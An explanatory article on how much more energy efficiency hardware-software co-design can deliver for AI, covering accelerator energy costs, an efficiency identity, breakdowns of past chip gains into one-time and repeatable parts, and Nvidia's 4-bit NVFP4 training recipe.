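# How Much More Efficiency Hardware-Software Co-Design Can Deliver for AI

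## What co-design means and how its gains are measured

Hardware-software co-design means designing chips, number formats, software and models together, so that each suits the others. In artificial intelligence it centres on the accelerator, a chip built mainly for the matrix arithmetic of neural networks. The best-known accelerators are Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). AlexNet, the image classifier that started the deep-learning boom in 2012, ran on a GPU with a top speed of 1.6 trillion operations a second (Lemieux and Overton, *The Rise of Low Precision Floating Point*, 2026). A GPU in one of Nvidia's 72-GPU racks now has a top speed of 2,500 trillion (*Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining*, 2026). Smaller transistors account for part of that rise, and numbers stored in fewer bits and more specialised circuits account for much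 of the rest.

The 16-bit number format BF16 is an example of co-design. Google's programmers had been saving storage by keeping only the top 16 bits of each 32-bit number. Jouppi (2025), in *Architectures for the AI Era*, recalls that the engineers designing the second TPU realised the multipliers could take those 16-bit numbers directly. As long as the additions stayed at 32 bits, the results would match the existing software's exactly. The number of logic gates in a multiplier grows with the square of the number of significant digits, so the narrower multiplier was far smaller, but a chip designer who knew nothing about the software would have had little reason to risk using it.

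Changing one part alone often achieves little. *TokenJoule* (Karfakis, Yao and colleagues, 2026) modelled clusters of Nvidia A100 GPUs with twice the memory capacity, twice the memory bandwidth or twice the arithmetic speed. With the software settings unchanged, no upgrade cut the energy used per token (a word or piece of a word that a language model reads or writes) by more than 6%. Adjusting the settings to suit the new hardware raised the savings to as much as 31%.

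### What an accelerator does

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers. Nearly all the work in a layer is multiplying a matrix of intermediate values by a matrix of learned numbers, called weights or parameters. Transformers, the design behind today's language models, are long sequences of these matrix multiplications with some simpler arithmetic in between, as Peake describes in *AI Chip Architectures*. Multiplying two matrices means multiplying pairs of numbers and adding up the products. Each multiplication comes with an addition, and together they count as two floating-point operations, or two FLOP. FLOP/s measures speed, and FLOP/J, operations per joule, measures energy efficiency.

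Ordinary processors waste energy on overhead when doing this work. Fetching and interpreting an instruction takes 10 to 4,000 times the energy of a simple addition, according to *Domain-Specific Hardware Accelerators*. The first TPU reduced this overhead with a grid of 256 by 256 arithmetic units that pass numbers directly to their neighbours. According to Jouppi, this let the chip use each fetched number more than 100 times.

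Language models use this arithmetic in both training and inference. During training, thousands of tokens pass through the same weights at once, and the system then adjusts the weights to reduce the errors. Inference has two phases. In the first, called prefill, the model processes the whole prompt in one pass. In the second, called decode, it generates one token at a time, because each new token depends on the one before. The system stores intermediate results for earlier tokens in a KV cache and reads them back for each new token, so the model doesn't have to reprocess the whole text at every step.

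The weights and the cache usually sit in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips beside the accelerator. In slides for a January 2026 talk, *Computational Challenges on the Road to AGI*, John Hennessy of Stanford says HBM has 15 times the bandwidth per channel of ordinary memory modules and uses a quarter of the power per access.

Large models need many chips. A scale-up domain is a group of accelerators connected by links fast enough that they work almost like a single accelerator. It contains 72 GPUs in Nvidia's racks and up to 9,216 chips in Google's newest pods. A slower scale-out network joins these domains into a cluster. As Google Cloud explains in *Scale a model on TPUs*, adding chips reduces computing time but increases communication, and past some point the communication takes longer than the computing.

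Peak performance is the speed a chip would reach with every arithmetic unit busy. Delivered performance is the speed a real workload gets, and utilization is delivered divided by peak. Sources can list different peaks for the same chip. Epoch AI's *How much energy does ChatGPT use* puts the peak of Nvidia's H100 at 989 trillion FLOP/s, while *Position* (2026), a paper on the energy cost of inference, lists 1,979 trillion. The larger number applies only when half the values are zeros in a pattern that the chip can skip, so confusing the two changes the calculated utilization by a factor of two.

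### Why moving data matters more than arithmetic

The standard energy figures come from a 2014 keynote by the engineer Mark Horowitz. A 16-bit multiplication used 1.1 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), and fetching 64 bits from off-chip memory used 1,300 to 2,600. People still quote these numbers as if they were current. For example, *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) applies the memory figure to "modern process technologies", though its own chart is labelled 45 nanometres, a manufacturing process from around 2008. Lemieux and Overton give newer figures for 7-nanometre chips, but that process is also behind today's most advanced ones.

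| Operation | Horowitz, 45 nm | Lemieux and Overton, 7 nm |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit multiplication | 1.1 pJ | 0.21 pJ |
| 32-bit multiplication | 3.7 pJ | 1.31 pJ |
| Reading 64 bits from small on-chip memory | 10 pJ | 7.5 pJ |
| Reading 64 bits from HBM | none given | 350 pJ |
| Reading 64 bits from ordinary off-chip memory | 1,300–2,600 pJ | 1,300 pJ |

A 64-bit read delivers four 16-bit numbers, so fetching one number takes a quarter of the read's energy. On Horowitz's figures, that is the energy of 300 to 600 multiplications. On the 7-nanometre figures, with HBM, it is the energy of about 420. The ratio is roughly unchanged because HBM reduced the energy of fetching by about the same factor as smaller transistors reduced the energy of multiplying.

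Measurements on actual GPUs are in the same range. Karfakis and colleagues use 0.70 picojoules per 16-bit FLOP on the A100 and 105 per byte from HBM, so fetching one 16-bit number takes as much energy as 300 FLOP. The coefficients in *From Tokens to Watt-hours* (Vartziotis, Kosteli and colleagues, 2026) give a ratio of about 360 for the newer H100. These figures cover the whole trip from the memory stack into the chip. The memory device alone uses 3.44 picojoules per bit for the HBM3e generation, according to *RPU* (2026), compared with nearly 12 for the whole trip on the H100.

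The share of energy a chip spends moving data depends on how often it reuses what it fetches. In a large matrix multiplication, it reuses each number hundreds or thousands of times. Liu, Mo and colleagues (2026), in *Joule is FLOP*, multiplied two 8,192-by-8,192 matrices on Nvidia's B200 and found that all data movement took 17.9% of the energy, with reads from HBM taking only 3.8%.

In decode for a single user, by contrast, the chip fetches each weight and uses it for only one multiplication and one addition. With the A100 figures, the fetch takes 210 picojoules and the arithmetic takes 1.4, a ratio of 150 to 1. Serving 32 users in one batch spreads the fetch across all of them and lowers the ratio to about 5 to 1, though the chip must still read each user's KV cache separately. The imbalance also limits speed, because the arithmetic units sit idle while they wait for data.

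### The efficiency identity

One equation organizes everything that follows from these facts:

**tokens per joule = peak FLOP per joule × utilization ÷ FLOP per token**

A chip's peak speed times its utilization gives the FLOP it delivers each second. Dividing that by the FLOP needed per token gives tokens per second, and dividing again by the chip's power in watts gives tokens per joule. The formulas in *CCL-Bench 1.0* (2026) give the FLOP needed per token as about 2 per active parameter in inference and 6 in training, plus an attention term that grows with the length of the text. Active parameters are the ones a model uses for a given token, which in some models are only a fraction of the total.

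Epoch AI used the same arithmetic to estimate the energy of a ChatGPT query. It assumed 100 trillion FLOP per query, which an H100 at peak would finish in 0.1 seconds. At 10% utilization, a rough guess for inference clusters, the query would take one second. An H100 is rated at 700 watts, but servers and data-centre overhead bring the total to as much as 1,500 watts, so the query would use 1,500 joules, or about 0.4 watt-hours. Epoch then multiplied by 70%, because chips in service draw less than their maximum power, and got 0.3 watt-hours.

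That last step is needed because the identity, as written, holds only if the chip always draws its rated power. For large matrix multiplications this is a fair assumption: Liu and colleagues report that they keep the B200's arithmetic units busy in about 95% of clock cycles and pin the chip to its 1,000-watt cap. (The chip slows its clock to stay under the cap, so the delivered share of peak speed can be below 95%.)

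For decode, it is a bad assumption that a chip draws its rated power. Manohararajah and Thangarasa (2026), in *The Most Efficient Single-Chip Processor for the Next Token*, measured a B300 drawing 461 watts with one user and 869 with sixteen. Karfakis and colleagues found A100 runs whose durations were within 10% of each other but whose energy per GPU differed by up to 6.6 times. Multiplying the identity by rated power over average power drawn corrects for this, but without a power measurement a decode estimate should be treated as rough.

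Each co-design lever mainly affects one term. Each term has its own headroom, which is the ratio of the best value the levers could reach to today's value.

| Term | Levers that act on it | Headroom |
|---|---|---|
| Peak FLOP per joule | Narrower number formats, better circuits and transistors | Best reachable ÷ today's |
| Utilization | Memory, links between chips, optics, batching, software | Best reachable ÷ today's |
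| FLOP per token | Sparsity, fewer active parameters, other model changes | Today's ÷ lowest at the same quality |

Unlike the other terms, FLOP per token is better when it is lower. Utilization is the only term with an obvious ceiling, 100%. A workload at 10% utilization can therefore gain at most a factor of 10 from higher utilization, and one at 80% can gain at most a factor of 1.25.

Multiplying the headrooms gives the total, provided no gain is counted twice. Double counting is an easy mistake to make. Narrower formats raise peak FLOP per joule, but they also raise utilization in decode because the chip has fewer bytes to move. Reporting conventions make the mistake easier still. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* covers training runs in a 4-bit format but divides their speed by the chip's 16-bit peak. That is reasonable for comparing training speeds, but a forecaster who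 multiplies the resulting "utilization" by the chip's 4-bit peak counts the gain from the 4-bit format twice.

The term "best reachable" also needs care. Manohararajah and Thangarasa, who work for the chip start-up Exstill, calculated the energy of the bare arithmetic behind one token from a small model, Qwen3-1.7B. It needs 3.6 billion multiply-and-add pairs at 0.246 picojoules each, or 0.89 millijoules. The B300 used 994 millijoules per token with one user and 347 with sixteen, which is 1,120 and 391 times the energy of the arithmetic alone. The 391-fold gap is not a measure of the headroom for AI in general, because the model is tiny, the number of users is small, and Manohararajah and Thangarasa estimate that a hand-tuned software setup would halve the gap.

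The proposed chip, which exists only as a pre-silicon design, gives up flexibility to get near the floor and can run only one model architecture. Its estimated energy use on the unchanged model is 3.4 times the floor. Redesigning the model along with the chip, at the same quality, lowered the floor itself to 0.29 millijoules and the chip's total to 0.52. The method is useful for forecasting because it separates the energy required for the model's arithmetic from the multiple of that energy the hardware uses, and makes clear what stays fixed.

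### Why forecasts in different measures do not compare

Forecasts of AI hardware use different measures, including peak speed, FLOP per joule, tokens per megawatt and cost per token, but people often compare them directly. For Google's step from TPU v5p to the current v7, also called Ironwood, Hennessy's slides list a fivefold rise in peak 16-bit speed and a 2.7-fold rise in memory bandwidth. Google Cloud, using measurements from January 2026, reports a 3.7-fold fall in carbon emissions per FLOP, including emissions from manufacturing. All three figures can be right, but over three such generations, extrapolating the fivefold rise gives a total gain about six times as large as extrapolating the 2.7-fold rise.

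Peak speed doesn't account for power, so a bigger chip that draws more watts scores better without being any more efficient. FLOP per joule accounts for power but not for utilization or the model. Tokens per megawatt (strictly, tokens per second per megawatt) is tokens per joule times a million, so it covers all three terms of the identity. It also depends on operating choices unrelated to the chip. On the B300, going from one user to sixteen raised tokens per joule from 1.0 to 2.9, but each user waited three times as long for every token. The result also depends on whether power is measured at the chip or at the building. *Position* puts the industry-average facility at 1.56 watts drawn for every watt that reaches the computers, and the leading sites at under 1.1.

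Cost per token also depends on prices, which can change even when efficiency does not. Lemieux and Overton note that ordinary DDR5 memory became five times more expensive between September 2025 and August 2026, as factories shifted to making HBM. A machine built with DDR5 could have had a higher cost per token at the end of that period than at the start, with the same tokens per joule.

Converting peak speed to tokens per joule requires rated power, utilization and FLOP per token. Converting that to cost also requires hardware prices, electricity prices and the chip's working life.

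Even then, the token is an imperfect unit of comparison, because one model may need far more tokens than another to solve the same problem. *Token Arena* (2026) instead proposes measuring joules per correct answer, which is the energy per token times the number of tokens needed, divided by accuracy. By that measure, a chip that halves the energy per token brings no gain if the model designed for it needs twice as many tokens at the same accuracy.

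## Splitting past gains into one-time and repeatable parts

Some of the last decade's efficiency gains can't be repeated. Moving from 32-bit to 4-bit numbers brought a very large gain, but designers can't make that move again. Extending the decade's growth rate into the future assumes that they can repeat every past gain, so forecasters need to know how much of the total came from one-time changes.

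### Five factors behind a 5,000-fold gain

The best-known breakdown comes from Nvidia's chief scientist, Bill Dally. His *DL Efficiency Through Technology* (2024) charts the peak inference speed of single Nvidia chips, which rose from 3.94 trillion operations a second for the K20X in 2012 to 20,000 trillion for the B200 in 2024. That is a 5,076-fold gain, which he rounds to 5,000. He puts the gain in energy efficiency over the same 12 years at 1,250-fold, so power draw per chip must have risen about fourfold.

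Dally presented an earlier version in 2023, when the H100 was the newest chip, and Merritt summarised it for Nvidia's blog in *Heeding Huang's Law*. Comparing the two versions shows what the B200 added.

| Lever | K20X to H100 | K20X to B200 |
|---|---|---|
| Number formats | 16x | 32x |
| Complex instructions | 12.5x | 12.5x |
| Manufacturing process | 2.5x | 3x |
| Sparsity (skipping zeros) | 2x | 2x |
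| Die size | none given | 2x |
| Product of the factors | 1,000x | 4,800x |
| Ratio on Dally's chart | 1,015x | 5,076x |

The products come within about 5% of the totals, which is as close as rounded factors can be expected to get. Individual factors could still be wrong, since one that is too high can offset another that is too low.

The total also overstates the gain in two ways. It treats operations at different precisions as equal, so it compares 32-bit arithmetic on the K20X with 4-bit arithmetic on the B200. It also includes the 2x gain from sparsity, which depends on zeros the chip can skip, as does the higher of the H100's two listed peaks. Without the sparsity gain, the total is about 2,500-fold.

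Figures in Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) lead to a different split from Dally's. The H100 runs 8-bit arithmetic about 30 times as fast as ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, and sparsity doubles that to 60. Its ordinary 32-bit speed is therefore about 66 trillion operations a second, 17 times the K20X's. By this count, number formats, instructions and sparsity together contributed 60x and everything else 17x, whereas Dally attributes 400x to those three and 2.5x to everything else.

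Both counts are defensible. Nvidia used much of the H100's silicon for low-precision matrix units, and the chip's 32-bit speed would otherwise have been higher. Still, 2.5x looks too low for the total gain from more transistors and more power. Because the factors multiply, it makes sense to compare their shares on a logarithmic scale. On that scale, formats and instructions account for 77% of the gain up to the H100 by Dally's count and 49% by the other.

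### How matrix instructions spread a fixed cost

Dally puts the overhead of an instruction at 30 picojoules (in 45-nanometre terms), regardless of how much arithmetic follows. This covers fetching and decoding the instruction and fetching the numbers it works on. One 16-bit multiply-and-add takes 1.5 picojoules, so a chip that issued a separate instruction for each would spend 31.5 picojoules per operation, only 1.5 of them on arithmetic.

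Nvidia addressed this by making each instruction do more arithmetic. One type of instruction multiplies four pairs of numbers and adds the results. Later types multiply whole blocks of a matrix at once.

| Instruction | Energy of the arithmetic | Overhead on Dally's slide | Overhead ÷ arithmetic | Overhead ÷ total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One 16-bit multiply-and-add | 1.5 pJ | 2,000% | 2,000% | 95% |
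| Four-pair dot product | 6 pJ | 500% | 500% | 83% |
| 16-bit matrix multiply | 110 pJ | 22% | 27% | 21% |
| 8-bit matrix multiply | 160 pJ | 16% | 19% | 16% |

The percentages on the slide appear to use two different definitions. For the two small instructions they match overhead divided by arithmetic, and for the two matrix instructions they match overhead divided by the total. Dally doesn't mention the change, but no single definition reproduces all four numbers.

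If overhead is 16% of total energy, removing all of it would improve efficiency by about 1.19x (1 ÷ 0.84). The National Academies' *Efficiency Through Technology Advancement* (2025), the written record of the workshop where Dally spoke, puts the overhead below 10%, which would cap the gain at 1.11x. Dally also said in the 2023 talk that Nvidia's GPUs had become as efficient as dedicated accelerators, which is consistent with a limit this low.

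By the same numbers, complex instructions once helped so much because they cut total energy from 21 times the energy of the arithmetic to 1.19 times. That 18-fold reduction is somewhat more than the 12.5x Dally credits to them. The bound covers only the energy of handling instructions, not the energy of bringing weights in from HBM, which dominates decode for a single user.

### A test for one-time gains

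A technique's gain is one-time if the technique acts on a quantity with a fixed limit and today's chips are already close to that limit. To show this, a forecaster has to name the quantity and the limit and measure how far current practice is from the limit. Saying that a trend can't go on forever isn't enough, because it gives no number.

Complex instructions pass easily. The quantity is overhead as a share of energy, the limit is zero, and at most 1.19x remains.

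Number formats can't go below one bit per number, and three of the five possible halvings from 32 bits have already happened. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, updated in November 2026, gives the rule of thumb that halving the precision roughly doubles a chip's throughput. By that rule, the two remaining halvings would give at most 4x, and only if models stayed accurate. Epoch sees "little or no room to shrink further". The gain from each halving has also dropped. Dally credits the two halvings from 32 to 8 bits with 16x, or 4x each, and the halving from 8 to 4 bits with only 2x.

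Smaller transistors are less clearly a one-time gain, because engineers keep moving the limit on how small they can be. But the gain has been modest, about 10% a year (3x over 12 years). Dally told the workshop that he expected little improvement from more advanced manufacturing.

Chips have not used up the possible gains from sparsity, the share of values that are zero, though further gains may disappoint. Skipping the zeros doubles the speed if half the values are zero, and could in principle increase it 10x if 90% are. Current chips are far from 10x, and much real work doesn't get even 2x.

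Nvidia's B200 joins two dies, each as large as lithography machines can print, and its next chip could join four. Adding a second die roughly doubles speed, power and silicon together, so it barely changes operations per joule. Forecasts of chip speed should therefore include gains from adding dies, but forecasts of efficiency should not.

So 400x of Dally's 4,800x came from number formats and complex instructions, which are now close to their limits. At the workshop, Dally described both as "largely mined out" and expected the next gains to come from sparsity. His employer sells chips on the promise of continued improvement, so he had little reason to be pessimistic. But in answer to a question at the same event, he named number formats as a source of further savings, and his closing slide lists them among the sources of a further 10x. The two positions are compatible if the remaining gain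 from formats is worth having but much smaller than 32x.

John Hennessy took a similar view in his January 2026 talk. He wrote that the first decade of domain-specific chips was near its end, with the "easy gains largely harvested", and that further progress would need new algorithms, models, architectures and manufacturing technology together. He gave no estimate, so this is an experienced architect's opinion.

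### The accelerator wall

Dally's factors don't establish how much of the gain came from chip design and how much from better transistors. In *The Accelerator Wall*, Fuchs and Wentzlaff (2019) developed a way to separate the two.

One model estimates what a chip should achieve on physical grounds alone, given its manufacturing process, area, clock speed and power limit. It is based on the datasheets of 1,612 CPUs and 1,001 GPUs and on published scaling equations. Because large chips are hard to fill, the model assumes that the number of transistors grows as area divided by the square of the process size, raised to the power 0.877. It also accounts for heat. An 800-square-millimetre chip at 5 nanometres should have about 1,000 times the throughput of the model's small 45-nanometre baseline, but an 800-watt power limit cuts that to about 300 times.

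They then compared specialised chips built for the same task:

**chip specialization return = actual gain ÷ gain expected from the transistors**

A return of 1 means the newer chip is better only because its transistors are better. Anything above 1 comes from design, including software and algorithms.

Bitcoin mining was the most extreme case. Speed per square millimetre rose 510-fold between mining chips made at 130 nanometres and those made at 16. Better transistors accounted for a factor of 307, leaving a factor of 1.7 for better design, and the design gain did not grow in the last two years of the data. Miners had already made a large, one-time design gain when they moved from general-purpose processors to dedicated chips. Similarly, GPU frame rates in video games rose 13- to 16-fold over several generations, while the gain from design stayed between 1.0x and 1.6x.

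The results for neural networks were different. On reprogrammable chips called FPGAs, AlexNet's speed rose about 24-fold in four years, and the specialization return reached up to 6x. Fuchs and Wentzlaff explained in an article for SIGARCH, a professional group for computer architects, that design returns fade once a task is fixed, well studied and already served by massively parallel hardware. There are only so many good ways to lay out a given computation on a given number of transistors, and each provides a one-time gain.

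Bitcoin is a poor guide to AI in one respect. Miners must compute an exact hash function, so chip designers can't switch to a 4-bit version to save work. Neural networks tolerate changes to the computation, so designers could reduce the precision while researchers found ways to keep the models accurate. This is why co-design has given AI far more than 1.7x. It also suggests that the gains would stop when models no longer tolerate simpler arithmetic or fewer operations.

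The paper's method has held up better than its numerical forecasts, which now look too low. For neural networks on FPGAs, Fuchs and Wentzlaff projected further gains of 2.1x to 3.4x in speed and 2.7x to 3.5x in energy efficiency. They assumed that 5 nanometres would be the last manufacturing process, but factories have since gone past it. On Dally's chart, the peak speed of Nvidia's best chip rose 16-fold between the A100 in 2020 and the B200 in 2024, partly through narrower number formats. FPGAs and GPUs are different enough that this doesn't clearly refute the forecasts, and Fuchs and Wentzlaff warned that four years of data made neural networks hard to predict.

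### What smaller transistors can still give

*Defying Moore* (2025), an article in the magazine *Communications of the ACM*, estimates the gain from process alone. It sorts the work in a deep-learning program into three kinds, according to whether arithmetic, memory bandwidth or delays in fetching data limit its speed. The overall speedup then follows from Amdahl's law:

**speedup = 1 ÷ (r_bw/s_bw + r_c/s_c + r_l/s_l)**

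Each *r* is the share of running time spent on one kind of work, and each *s* is how much faster that work becomes. The subscripts stand for bandwidth, compute and latency.

A typical language-model workload spends 64% of its running time limited by compute, 26% by memory bandwidth and 10% by latency. Moving from 12 to 3 nanometres makes the compute-limited work 14.5 times faster, because 6.7 times as many circuits fit in the same area and each runs about 2.2 times as fast. Bandwidth-limited work gets no faster, because memory bandwidth doesn't depend on the logic process. Latency-limited work speeds up by roughly the square root of 6.7, or 2.6 times. The new running time is 0.044 + 0.26 + 0.039 = 0.343 of the old one, a speedup of 2.9 times.

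Traditional readings of Moore's law would predict 8x for the same move. Even infinitely fast arithmetic would raise the result only to about 3.3x, because the bandwidth-limited work would still take just as long. Gains from the remaining steps are smaller, at an estimated 1.45x from 7 to 3 nanometres and an implied 1.1x or so from 5 to 3 nanometres.

As a forecast of process gains, 2.9x is probably on the high side. In a test on the step from Nvidia's V100 to its A100, the model's predictions for six benchmark programs were never too low and sometimes much too high (1.8x against a measured 1.2x for a recommendation system). The article's scaling table is even less encouraging for efficiency, putting power at 0.43 of the 12-nanometre level at both 5 and 3 nanometres. The main caveat is that the model holds memory bandwidth fixed. A new generation that also has faster memory will therefore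 gain more than predicted, but the extra gain comes from the memory.

The article mainly argues that better chip design can outweigh a less advanced manufacturing process. In its simulations, a specialised 12-nanometre chip outperforms the 7-nanometre A100 and the 5-nanometre H100. This seems to conflict with the Bitcoin result, but GPUs are less specialised than mining chips and have large register files and 64-bit arithmetic units that AI doesn't need. Better design could therefore plausibly improve on GPUs, though a simulated chip is weak evidence for how much.

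### What the measured trends show

Epoch AI tracks the same chips but doesn't assign causes to their gains. *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years* (Rahman, 2024) reports that speed at 16-bit precision grew 36% a year, and that specialised formats and matrix units added further gains. According to Epoch's November 2026 overview, raw performance per chip has grown about 1.6x a year since 2015.

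Epoch's energy-efficiency figures are inconsistent. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) gives a doubling time of two years, which matches its title. The 2026 overview keeps the 40% but gives a doubling time of 2.7 years, which would mean about 29% a year. According to the overview, the B200 does roughly three times as much computation per watt as the A100, released four years earlier. That is about 32% a year, so the slower rate fits recent chips better.

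| Measure | Growth per year | Doubling time | Gain over 12 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak speed, falling precision (Dally) | 103% | 1.0 years | 5,000x |
| Peak speed per chip since 2015 (Epoch AI) | 60% | 1.5 years | 280x |
| Speed at 16 bits (Rahman) | 36% | 2.3 years | 40x |
| Energy efficiency, falling precision (Dally) | 81% | 1.2 years | 1,250x |
| Energy efficiency, leading chips (Epoch AI) | 29–40% | 2.1–2.7 years | 21–57x |
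| Energy efficiency at 32 bits (Epoch AI) | 26% | 3.0 years | 16x |

The last column compounds each rate over 12 years so that the rows can be compared, even though the underlying data cover different periods. Most of the gap between 1,250x and 16x comes from one-time co-design gains. The 32-bit trend, from Epoch's 2023 study, excludes both narrower formats and matrix units.

Epoch's 26% a year is a better estimate of efficiency growth without the one-time gains than a figure derived from Dally's factors. Dividing his 1,250x by 400 for formats and instructions and by 2 for sparsity leaves 1.6x, less than the 3x he assigns to manufacturing alone. His factors describe speed, and evidently they didn't all carry over fully to efficiency. Even Epoch's rate benefited from the move from 28 to about 5 nanometres, and the estimates in *Defying Moore* suggest that the next few process steps will bring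 smaller gains.

### Whether new levers replace spent ones

Dally was optimistic in the 2023 talk. He said that a generation ago engineers could rely on ever smaller and faster transistors, but now they have to invent new techniques for each chip, and he could see several more to come. His chart supports his optimism. Nvidia added matrix instructions with the V100, sparsity with the A100, 8-bit floating point with the H100 and 4-bit floating point with the B200. A forecaster listing the remaining possible improvements in 2016 could easily have missed most of these. *Beyond Moore's Law* (Yazdanbakhsh, 2025) traces the history back to the 1960s and finds the same pattern of large jumps from new designs. Examples include the Anton machine for molecular simulation in 2008, which was 500 times faster than ordinary hardware, and Google's first TPU, with 30 to 80 times the operations per watt.

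The newest step in Dally's data, from the H100 to the B200, gives less support to the idea that past gains are repeatable. Number formats contributed 2x, process 1.2x and die size 2x, with no new source of gains. The largest contribution to efficiency came from number formats, which he calls largely exhausted, and doubling the die area increased speed but used more silicon and power. Gains from new design changes have also shrunk. Formats gave 32x and complex instructions 12.5x, while sparsity, the most recent design change on his list, has given a nominal 2x.

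Price data support a more optimistic view. Epoch AI measures computing performance per dollar in bit-operations, which multiply a chip's speed by the width of its numbers, so halving the width while doubling the speed does not count as a gain. On that measure, performance per dollar still rose 49% a year between 2023 and the end of 2025. It grew 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as Nvidia's Blackwell chips came to dominate spending. These figures can't establish how much efficiency improved, though, because performance per dollar also changes with profit margins and the mix of buyers. The data also count Google's and Amazon's own chips at close to procurement cost, which makes their performance per dollar look better.

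The best evidence for a new source of efficiency gains comes from outside arithmetic. In the year to November 2026, the world's capacity for agentic inference (running AI systems that carry out long tasks) grew 4.6-fold, while 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. Epoch's inference index counts memory and links between chips as well as FLOP/s. The ratio implies that newly sold chips became about 1.8 times better at this work relative to their arithmetic speed. Nvidia's engineers have also shifted their attention beyond arithmetic. NVIDIA (2026) describes five ways to use co-design to save space in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and *Nvidia details Rubin architectural optimizations for inference* (Kampman, 2026) covers improvements from the GPU to the whole rack.

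So new ways to improve efficiency have appeared, but they act on a different term of the efficiency identity. Memory and links raise utilization, which has a ceiling, so their gains are also one-time. Model changes lower FLOP per token, which has no established floor. Dally's slide reads "Model efficiency has also improved – overall gain > 1000x". This is interpreted in the National Academies' record as a more than 1,000-fold improvement from software alone, but it might instead refer to the total gain.

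Lowering a chip's voltage can also raise peak FLOP per joule, though Dally's list leaves it out. Nvidia researchers built a small 5-nanometre test chip that reached 95.6 trillion operations per joule on 4-bit numbers, nearly five times the 20 trillion that the B200's headline speed implies at 1,000 watts. The test chip was running at very low voltage, on inputs that were half zeros. Its clock runs at 152 megahertz at the bottom of its voltage range and 1,760 at the top, so matching its top throughput at the lowest voltage would take nearly 12 times as much silicon. A company with plenty of chips but little electricity might accept that trade, but few buyers would now, while chips are scarce and expensive.

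## Estimating what four-bit training still saves

Nvidia's chips have offered 4-bit arithmetic since the B200 in 2024, but the move from 8-bit to 4-bit training is still under way. *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025), which sets out Nvidia's 4-bit training method, describes 8-bit training as widely adopted and 4-bit training as the next step. The saving from that step depends on how much of a training run can use 4-bit numbers without making the model worse.

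### How a 4-bit block format works

Four bits give 16 patterns, which in Nvidia's NVFP4 format stand for 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, each with a plus or minus sign. Real weights don't fit such a short list, so the chip handles numbers in blocks and stores a scale factor with each block. NVFP4 gives each block of 16 numbers an 8-bit scale and adds one 32-bit scale for the whole matrix. The block's scale normally maps its largest number to 6.

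*Four Over Six* (2025) gives the example of a block containing 10, 20, 30 and 40. Ignoring the matrix-wide scale, the ideal scale is 40 ÷ 6 = 6.67, and the closest available 8-bit scale is 6.5. The chip divides each number by 6.5 and rounds the result to the nearest value on the list. It later multiplies that value by 6.5 to approximate the original.

| Original | Divided by 6.5 | Nearest 4-bit value | Recovered number | Error |
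|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.5 | 9.75 | 2.5% |
| 20 | 3.08 | 3 | 19.5 | 2.5% |
| 30 | 4.62 | 4 | 26 | 13.3% |
| 40 | 6.15 | 6 | 39 | 2.5% |

The 30 has a large rounding error because it lands in the wide gap between 4 and 6. If the largest number maps to 4 instead, the scale becomes 10, and the four numbers turn into exactly 1, 2, 3 and 4. The method in *Four Over Six* picks between the two scales for each block. Any scaled number below 0.25 rounds to zero, so mapping the largest number to 4 loses more of the small ones. The cutoff is a 24th of the largest number when it maps to 6, and a 16th when it maps to 4.

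An NVFP4 block holds 16 four-bit numbers and a shared 8-bit scale, 72 bits in all, so the format actually uses 4.5 bits per number, as Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Pushing Intelligence to 4-bit*. The older MXFP4 standard uses only 4.25 because 32 numbers share each scale, but its scales must be powers of two, which in the worst case leaves the values 4 and 6 unused.

### Why training is harder to shrink than inference

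A rounding error during inference affects one answer but doesn't change the weights. Training builds the weights by adding up a huge number of small corrections, so rounding errors that lean in one direction accumulate. Thinking Machines Lab's *End‑to‑End 4‑Bit Training* gives the example of storing 3.2 when the nearest available values are 3 and 4. Rounding to 3 loses 0.2, so 1,000 such corrections would total 3,000 instead of 3,200.

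Training also does more kinds of arithmetic than inference, which multiplies matrices once per layer, in the forward pass. Training adds two backward multiplications per layer, one to pass the error signal to the previous layer and one to work out how to correct the weights. Both use gradients, many of which are tiny, and 4-bit blocks handle tiny numbers worst.

*Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), Nvidia's report on a 120-billion-parameter model, measured the damage from four-bit training on a smaller model. Nvidia trained two identical copies on 1 trillion tokens, one in BF16 and one in NVFP4, and the NVFP4 copy had about three times as many zero weight gradients. The BF16 copy had many tiny gradients in the same places, and the 4-bit format flushed them to zero. When Nvidia switched a partly trained 4-bit copy to BF16, the number of zeros returned to normal.

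### The recipe step by step

Nvidia's recipe has four parts, and each deals with one of these problems.

The backward pass swaps the rows and columns of each weight matrix, so blocks that run along the rows in the forward pass run along the columns in the backward pass. The same weight then gets two different rounded values, and the gradients are computed for a slightly different model from the one that made the prediction. To avoid this, the recipe gives each 16-by-16 square of weights a single scale, which works in both passes. Activations (the intermediate values passed between layers) and gradients keep the finer blocks of 16.

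The recipe then deals with outliers by rotating the data. One huge number in a block sets the scale, so its neighbours round to zero. A Hadamard transform, which multiplies the block by a matrix of +1s and −1s, spreads the huge number out. For example, a lone 8 among three zeros becomes 4, 4, 4, 4. Random sign flips stop awkward patterns from surviving the rotation. The chip doesn't have to undo the rotation, because both matrices in the multiplication get the same one and the rotations cancel, so (AH)(HᵀB) = AB. Nvidia applied this only to the multiplication that produces the weight gradients.

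Gradients also get a different kind of rounding, called stochastic rounding. It rounds 3.2 to 3 with 80% probability and to 4 with 20%, so the average is right. After rounding 3.2 a thousand times, the total is typically off by about 13, compared with 200 for ordinary rounding. Each result is noisier, though, which causes problems outside gradients. When Nvidia used stochastic rounding on the weights or activations of a 1.2-billion-parameter model, training diverged, meaning the model's errors rose sharply instead of shrinking.

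Last, Nvidia recommends keeping about 15% of the network, mostly at the end, in higher precision, because training diverged when every such layer used 4 bits. Embeddings, normalization and the softmax step in attention also keep their original formats, and the master copy of the weights stays at 32 bits.

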